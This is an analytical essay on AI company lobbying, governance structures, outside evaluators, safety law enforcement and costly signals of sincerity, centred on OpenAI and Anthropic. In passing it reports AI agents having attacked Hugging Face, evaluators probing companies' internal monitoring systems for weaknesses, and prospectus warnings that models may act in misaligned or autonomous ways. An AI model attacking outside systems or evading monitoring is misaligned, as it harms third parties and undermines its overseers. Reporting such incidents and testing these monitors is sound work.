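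The companies differed more clearly over federal preemption of state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That spring the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

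*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. OpenAI turned to what Lehane called "reverse federalism", getting enough large states to pass similar laws that they would amount to a national policy. Bordelon describes these as laws "the industry can live with". In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline. A company that wants uniform rules and expects to lose in Washington would do the same whether or not it cared about safety, but OpenAI was now supporting laws that bound it.

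### The rival political groups

Leading the Future, a political group that favours one national framework over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

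Anthropic made its gift as a company, so the gift belongs in the company's record. Brockman gave personally, and OpenAI was not among the donors that Leading the Future announced, so it would be wrong to write that OpenAI spent millions against the author of the RAISE Act. But a legislator considering a similar bill may not care whether the money came from Brockman or OpenAI, and Brockman helps run OpenAI, which has since praised New York's law. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by saying whether it agrees with Leading the Future's choice of targets.

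The $20 million donation is decent evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, which makes it harder to claim that its public requests are only for show. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, because a company seeking rules that suited it would also fund candidates who supported those rules.

### The California bills of 2026

In late August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules. Fortune (2026) called this a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer regulations.

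Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called on 9 September for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Newsom signed two of them that day. SB 813 sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

OpenAI announced its endorsement of these two bills only hours before the signing. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the Assembly had already passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August. Anthropic had endorsed both bills in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Neither endorsement committed the company to much. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813's framework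 voluntary, so a developer can apparently decline to have its models assessed.

The other two bills are more informative about OpenAI. SB 1119 would impose protections for children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 counts against the accusation that it talks about catastrophes to avoid rules on present harms, though how strongly depends on how much the bill would burden the company.

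| Company and measure | Public statement | Position taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU AI Act (2022–23) | Altman wants a licence that an agency can withdraw | Keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category | Parliament's text gave them lighter duties |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 (2024) | Supports federal regulation | Opposed, with no amendments proposed | Vetoed |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 (2024) | Companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks | Proposed weaker enforcement, then judged the benefits likely greater than the costs | Many amendments adopted, then vetoed |
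| OpenAI, SB 53 (2025) | Wants state rules to match federal and international ones | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance; no endorsement | Signed; OpenAI asked for additions in 2026 |
| Anthropic, SB 53 (2025) | Prefers federal rules but won't wait for them | Endorsed after the committee cut the audits | Signed |
| Both, RAISE Act (2025) | Want a federal standard | Anthropic's co-founder had doubts; both companies welcomed it after signing | Signed with amendments |
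| Both, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Outsiders should assess AI companies | Endorsed, Anthropic weeks earlier | Signed; SB 813 is voluntary |

### "We objected to the draft"

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. AI companies accused of hypocrisy usually reply that they want regulation and objected only to particular drafts.

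Anthropic has good evidence for this. It told legislators exactly what it would accept, moved towards support when they adopted many of its amendments, and endorsed the next bill before it became law. But it usually wanted the lighter version of a rule, so the reply won't do much to reassure someone who thinks SB 1047 was already too weak.

The reply is less convincing for OpenAI before 2026. A company that objects only to a draft should be able to describe a better one, but in August 2024 OpenAI pointed to bills that did something else. Its recent positions are firmer, but the company risks little by calling for a mandatory national law while the president opposes one. Lehane also promised to support state bills "until Congress acts". If Congress does act, one test will be whether OpenAI asks for a law that overrides stricter state rules.

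### What people who watch the lobbying say

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is a useful check on the idea that companies mainly seek rules to shut out rivals. It defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a rule that helps a company isn't capture if it also serves the public, and neither is a harmful rule that industry didn't influence.

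In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy yet.

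The experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence through academics (10) and control of information (9). Some cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 as examples of agenda-setting. SB 53 fits that description well, because legislators built it from practices the companies had already chosen. The legislators may also have had no better model to copy.

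These counts reflect which methods experts thought important and don't measure how much each method changed a law. The interviewer showed them a list of methods, which may have prompted some answers. Only four experts named donations as important, and they spoke before Leading the Future or Public First Action existed. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. One of the two articles they cite for this is Perrigo's, so their claim doesn't independently confirm the OpenAI case.

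They also warn that accusations of regulatory capture can themselves be self-serving, a warning that applies to the dispute of September 2026. An investor in AI start-ups, for example, has a financial reason to call a safety rule a barrier to entry.

### A test for capture

Four questions help to show whom a proposed rule would favour:

- Who would bear the cost, and would it weigh more on smaller firms?
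- Does a size limit exempt them, and what does the limit measure?
- Does the company accept liability for harm as well as audits?
- Would it support a rule that binds it more than its rivals?

Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 do well on the first three. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic wanted to let a state agency raise that threshold, which would have exempted more companies over time. Anthropic also wanted developers to share liability if flaws in their safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. Erick Erickson's complaint that Amodei's 2026 essay leaves out liability is fair, but Anthropic had made liability central to its proposal two years earlier.

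The fourth question is harder for Anthropic. It told legislators that its own policy, which resembled what the bill required, had been a reasonable burden. The bill would therefore have required little new work from Anthropic and more from large rivals that had no such policy. One former congressional staffer similarly told Wei and colleagues that large companies support regulation because they can turn what they already do into law and make competitors match it. OpenAI's 2026 request for monitoring during training fits this explanation too, since OpenAI had just built such monitoring for itself. But a careful company would also want its rivals to do what it does, so this pattern doesn't establish either company's motive. Neither company clearly backed a rule in the table above that would have bound it more than its closest rivals.

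Size limits can create their own problems. SB 1047's limit was based on training cost, whereas the main duties in SB 53 depend on revenue. A new company with rich investors and no sales could spend a billion dollars on a dangerous model and escape those duties. Smaller firms also lobby for exemptions. Two experts in the interview study mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

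Critics sometimes call a proposal a barrier to competition even when its terms suggest otherwise. In *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, Nair says that OpenAI's national proposal favours established firms, and also that it would exempt start-ups and models that anyone can download. If the exemption is real, it would help many of the firms that a barrier to competition would keep out.

### The antitrust exemption

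Amodei's proposal that leading companies agree to limit the pace of development does worse on this test than a safety audit would. An audit costs the company money, whereas a joint slowdown could save it some, because companies that no longer fear falling behind can spend less on training. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones.

Size limits count somewhat in the proposal's favor, since Amodei would slow only the best models. The antitrust exemption counts against it because it would reduce companies' liability. American companies harmed by an illegal agreement among competitors can sue for three times their losses, and an exemption would remove at least some of that risk. Whether the proposal would bind Anthropic more than its rivals depends on where the limit falls. A limit just above Anthropic's best model would hurt any company ahead of Anthropic.

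There is also good evidence that the idea is not a plot by the leading companies. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called on the companies to make an independently verified agreement to pace development (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). These legislators wrote the state laws that the companies had spent two years trying to shape, and Brockman's political group had campaigned against one of the three.

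In a passage quoted by Townhall, Amodei wrote that it would help for the government "to mediate or at least enable these discussions". If the government mediates, an official is present and can object if the companies start discussing prices or customers, whereas if it only enables the talks, it may only promise not to sue. OpenAI's representatives have already told reporters that they have talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to the Los Angeles Times.

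Congress has made narrower concessions before. A 1984 law lets companies that register a joint research venture with the government limit their antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A similar rule for AI could cover only agreements about safety limits, require the government to approve and publish each one, and expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. If Anthropic and OpenAI want the exemption for safety, they should be able to accept those terms. A refusal would be much better evidence for Sacks's theory than the request itself.

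## Find out who can overrule or penalise the company

An official who had to approve each safety agreement between AI companies could tell them no. Whether anyone can do that now bears more directly on the charge of gathering power than a speech or a donation does. The companies point to their boards and trusts, to outside evaluators and to the law. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Who appoints it, and who can dismiss it?
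2. What can it see?
3. What can it stop, or make the company pay?
4. Has it ever done so against management's wishes?

The fourth question is the hardest to satisfy. An unused power may still restrain a company, because managers avoid proposals they expect to be blocked, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a power that wouldn't work.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, was careful about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified, so an outsider could hardly ever show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

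In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive. Few large technology companies had a stronger internal check on paper.

OpenAI's board used its power on 17 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

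OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive and used it, but they couldn't make the decision last, because the staff and the money would have followed him. For the question of control, that result matters more than the reason for the dismissal. People often describe the episode as profit defeating safety, but a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

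The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, won concessions from OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both of them. In October 2025 they let the restructuring, which removed the cap on shareholders' returns, go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company and appoints and removes its directors. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release on safety grounds, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

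This is the best example in OpenAI's history of outsiders changing the company's plans. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely be overruling themselves. It helps that the safety committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release over management's objections.

Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit promises. The judge refused to block the restructuring while the case ran, but in January 2026 she let some of his claims go to a jury. A suit like this can fail for reasons unrelated to whether anyone broke a promise, such as the plaintiff having no right to sue or waiting too long. An outsider can therefore learn more about whether the 2015 promise was enforceable from the grounds of the judgment than from who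 won.

### Anthropic's Trust and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

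The Trust can't directly stop a release. It also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade the directors it had elected, or replace them.

Even the Trust's majority on Anthropic's board has been less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes a board of seven seats in early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors had elected one director, and the Trust had four seats, one of them vacant, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so he and the other two directors would have won a vote against the Trust's appointees. The Trust could presumably have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat.

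Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives a company owned by the seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote all the public shareholders on these matters. The Trust still elects most of the board.

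A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which calls this "a kind of failsafe" and says the required majority grows over time. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, adds that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms. Loops notes that the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large the majority has to be.

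Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, in International Business Times, explains that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' voting shares disappear. The Trust is therefore weakest while the present founders are in charge, when their critics would most want it to be strong. The Trust has elected directors, but it isn't publicly known to have removed one or blocked a release.

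Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google, has less governance structure to examine. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of the executives. DeepMind's founders had wanted more legal independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Some of that difference is probably due to having a published structure, and the panel had no public evidence of how Anthropic's Trust would perform in a serious conflict.

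### Staff who speak out

Employees know things that trustees and regulators learn only if somebody tells them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never taken any back, and released former staff from the terms.

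Because the terms were secret, outsiders could not take them into account. Until May 2024, they could have taken former employees' silence as a sign that those employees had little to complain about.

The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The best-known case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025. At Meta's request, an arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting it. Most of the book isn't about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta could easily conclude that criticising the company publicly would carry a similar risk.

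OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and California's SB 53 has since added legal protection. Under the law, a large developer must give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer in another role who notices such a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws.

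The protected list doesn't include private evaluators, which may matter in light of a dispute at OpenAI. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Both sides could be describing the same conversations, since nearly anything useful to an evaluator is also sensitive. The published facts don't show which side is correct, but they show why an evaluator needs a written right to talk to staff in private.

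### Embedded evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" to a company. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Conrad Stosz, now at the evaluation group Transluce, told the Los Angeles Times that the meaning of embedding was "a little ambiguous".

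Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would fail.

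*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
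|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Much the same as the second level | METR |

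Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the design is off limits for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for rivals. It adds that Anthropic can share design details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The six can't discuss what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

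OpenAI was slower, and wrote in an October post quoted by CNBC that it was still finalising contracts. It had given some access, though. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published on 22 October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. It argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic chose METR and METR can't delay a release. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect.

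An evaluator that can only publish its findings may still change what a company does. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems doing AI research. It expected Anthropic to change the public report, so it then issued an updated review and listed the differences between its two versions. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In both cases Anthropic had invited the criticism and could act on it easily. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic responds when it wants to sell a model that METR calls too dangerous.

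The weaker version of the argument about ties is about money. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, uses his Anthropic shares to support foundations that support METR. Protos repeats the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it hasn't verified it. Forbes put the donated shares at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's valuation in May. The head of Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation.

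METR responds that it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It accepts free use of their models, which it needs for its tests. It announced about $71 million in commitments from donors over six months, and its backers include foundations with no obvious interest in Anthropic, such as Packard and Pew. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that some of METR's donors gain when Anthropic does.

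The stronger version concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Its chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Some ties are inevitable, because few people understand these systems without having worked with the small number of people who build them. But METR could keep anyone with a close relationship with someone at Anthropic off its Anthropic team, and publish that rule.

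METR has described its role more modestly than its supporters do. Its earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said it had not meant to claim that it audited companies or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that standard, since it is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a direct and undisputed interest in keeping Anthropic happy, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR.

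### What the law requires and what a breach costs

Under SB 53, developers above the revenue limit must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
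- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models used only inside the company
- make no materially false or misleading statement about those risks, or about how they manage them

Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, which go up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. The fine alone would deter very little, although the state could count several violations in one episode, and a public finding might well cost the company more in lost customers.

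Critics object more strongly to what the law lets companies choose. Anthropic satisfies SB 53 with its separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner, because it defines tiers of risk without tying safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, since Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

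Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This argument has some merit, since the risk of fines encourages loose wording and Anthropic would probably have cut the voluntary policy back if it had made it the legal one. But Anthropic weakened its defence by dropping the voluntary policy's pause pledge about two months after publishing the compliance framework.

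Putting the old policy under SB 53 wouldn't have protected that pledge. The law lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons, which is roughly what Anthropic did with version 3.0. Even after the split, the voluntary policy carries more legal risk than critics suggest. SB 53 bans false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban seems broad enough to cover lying about following the voluntary policy, although no court has tested this.

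Gallagher would take the writing of standards away from the companies. American accountants follow rules from an independent board that a federal regulator oversees. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses private bodies to work out the methods. Dean Ball, by contrast, argues that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards while the technology changes so quickly. That is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute, but a weaker one against having an outsider check whether a company kept to its own limits.

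| Measure | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation | No such power in the act |
| New York, RAISE Act | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No such power in the amended act |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
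| White House accord | Nobody | None | No |

The EU has the strongest powers in every column that matters here. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year alone would be about $490 million. On the fourth question, though, the EU's power is as untried as the Trust's, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may hesitate to use it.

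SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards, security and governance. It doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards or require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 is worth checking for either requirement, because a bill with neither would mostly repeat SB 53 in another state.

In the White House accord, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which the state laws of California and New York don't require. But they can ignore the accord without legal consequence, so President Trump was right to call the arrangement self-policing when he praised the executives for doing a "tremendous" job of it.

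### When a false safety claim breaks the law

American consumer law forbids some safetywashing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. In 2024 it took action against Evolv, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, over claims about how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

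Evolv had made a claim about a product that somebody could test. Most statements about AI safety are harder to reach:

| Statement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| "Our approach is industry-leading" | Low, because courts treat vague boasts as sales talk |
| "We will dedicate a fifth of our computing power to safety" | Low to moderate; a broken promise is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it |
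| "We tested this model for biological risks before release" | High if it is false, because it states a fact that records can disprove |

Under consumer law, the claim must also matter to buyers. A hospital choosing a chatbot may care a great deal whether the company tested it for false medical answers, but not at all what share of the chips a research team gets. So consumer law protects better against false claims about a product's everyday behaviour than against broken promises about catastrophes. SB 53's ban on false statements fills part of that gap.

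Tom's Guide notes that the FTC has opened an inquiry into the AI companies. Outsiders can learn little from an inquiry until the commission finds fault with a particular statement and explains what was wrong with it.

Securities law becomes stricter once a company sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Opinions get more protection, but an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. Some courts have allowed suits over warnings that something "could" happen when it already had. The protection that American law gives to listed companies' forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering.

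### What Anthropic told investors

Lawyers draft a prospectus with those suits in mind, so it is useful to compare it with the company's publicity. Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of risk factors. The company writes that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse it or let it act with too much autonomy. It warns that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". It also cites its recent hacking incidents, which makes it harder for an investor to complain that Anthropic presented a known problem as hypothetical. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company also says that a catastrophe could do more damage than the company could insure against.

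Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and suggests a second prospectus for the public. The law requires companies to tell investors what might cost them money, so the omission isn't evidence of concealment. But Anthropic wrote its most legally careful published account of AI's dangers for its shareholders.

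Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary problem. He also thought the company understated how much it would give up for safety, though it does warn investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. If AI companies talk up danger as advertising, Anthropic should have emphasised it in a share offering. The tone Mowshowitz describes is therefore some evidence against that theory, although lawyers tend to tone down any document.

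The larger difference concerns AI systems that help to build their successors. In September, Amodei gave these systems as a main reason for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents them as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The two documents are consistent if Amodei wants everybody to slow down together and intends to race until they do. Investors who read both would know that, but someone who read only the essay could reasonably have expected Anthropic to be more reluctant to go ahead.

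## Weigh acts that cost the company something

Anthropic gave up little by publishing Amodei's essay, and a company using safety claims only to evade accountability could have published the same words. Giving up a contract or delaying a model is better evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have been less likely to do it. Researchers call such an act a costly signal.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and describes four kinds:

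- Tying hands: a company makes a public promise, so that breaking it would be embarrassing.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start, for example by building a facility for testing models.
- Installment costs: it commits itself to paying later, for example by keeping up a system of verification.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but may recover some of the money, for example through research that makes models easier to understand.

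Public promises are probably the weakest of these for AI companies. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge and paid for it mostly in criticism.

### How far an act should change your mind

Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to be using it as cover. Here "sincere" means that the company would accept a serious loss for the sake of safety. A sincere company has a 0.6 chance of publishing an unflattering test result, and a company using safety as cover has a 0.3 chance. (All the chances in this example are invented.) If the company publishes the result, the probability that it is sincere becomes

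(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67.

Now suppose that it cancels a finished product because of the result. A sincere company would do this with a chance of 0.4, and a company using safety as cover with a chance of 0.05. The probability of sincerity becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

Cancelling the product is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing the result, even though most sincere companies wouldn't cancel, because a sincere company is eight times as likely as an insincere one to cancel but only twice as likely to publish. The size of the loss matters only because it usually deters an insincere company more than a sincere one. If it deterred both equally, the probability that the company is sincere would stay at 0.5.

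The starting estimate matters too. Someone who gave the company only a 20% chance of being sincere would move to 33% after it published the result, or 67% after it cancelled the product. Failing to make a great sacrifice is fairly weak evidence of insincerity. If the company in the example kept selling its product, someone who started at 50% would drop only to 39%.

Nobody can measure these chances for a real company, but four questions help estimate them: what the company gave up, for how long, whether it had a choice, and what it gained. If it had no choice, a sincere company and an insincere one would have done the same thing. If it gained a lot, an insincere company would also have had a reason to act.

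### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later insisted on using Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says months of negotiations had reached an impasse by 27 February, when Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. At about the same time, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI.

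Anthropic gave up a contract worth about 4% of its 2025 sales, which were $4.6 billion according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The designation also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of them were unaffected. But Anthropic could not be sure of that when it refused. It says the Pentagon had already threatened it with the designation, which the government had never before applied to an American company.

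The dispute was still going on in November. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, a request that usually fails but may have a better chance here because the two courts disagreed.

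Anthropic had a choice, since it could have signed the contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found the supply-chain designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its advocacy on AI safety. Anthropic lost the case on this reasoning, but the finding makes the refusal better evidence of sincerity because it ties the punishment to something the company chose to do.

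Anthropic's refusal may have earned it goodwill among staff and customers, to whom it presents itself as the careful company. CNA reports that sales reached $11.6 billion between April and June 2026, nearly fifteen times the figure a year earlier, but attributes much of the growth to businesses using Claude for software and office work. Anthropic could afford the refusal, though it couldn't have known that in February. Its prospectus still describes the conflict with the Pentagon as a risk to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

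A company that cared only about revenue would more likely have signed, or accepted wording so vague that both sides could claim success. The refusal therefore looks more like cancelling the product in the invented example than publishing the test result. Anthropic refused when other companies had loosened their rules on military work, and this is good evidence that it will lose money to keep those two limits.

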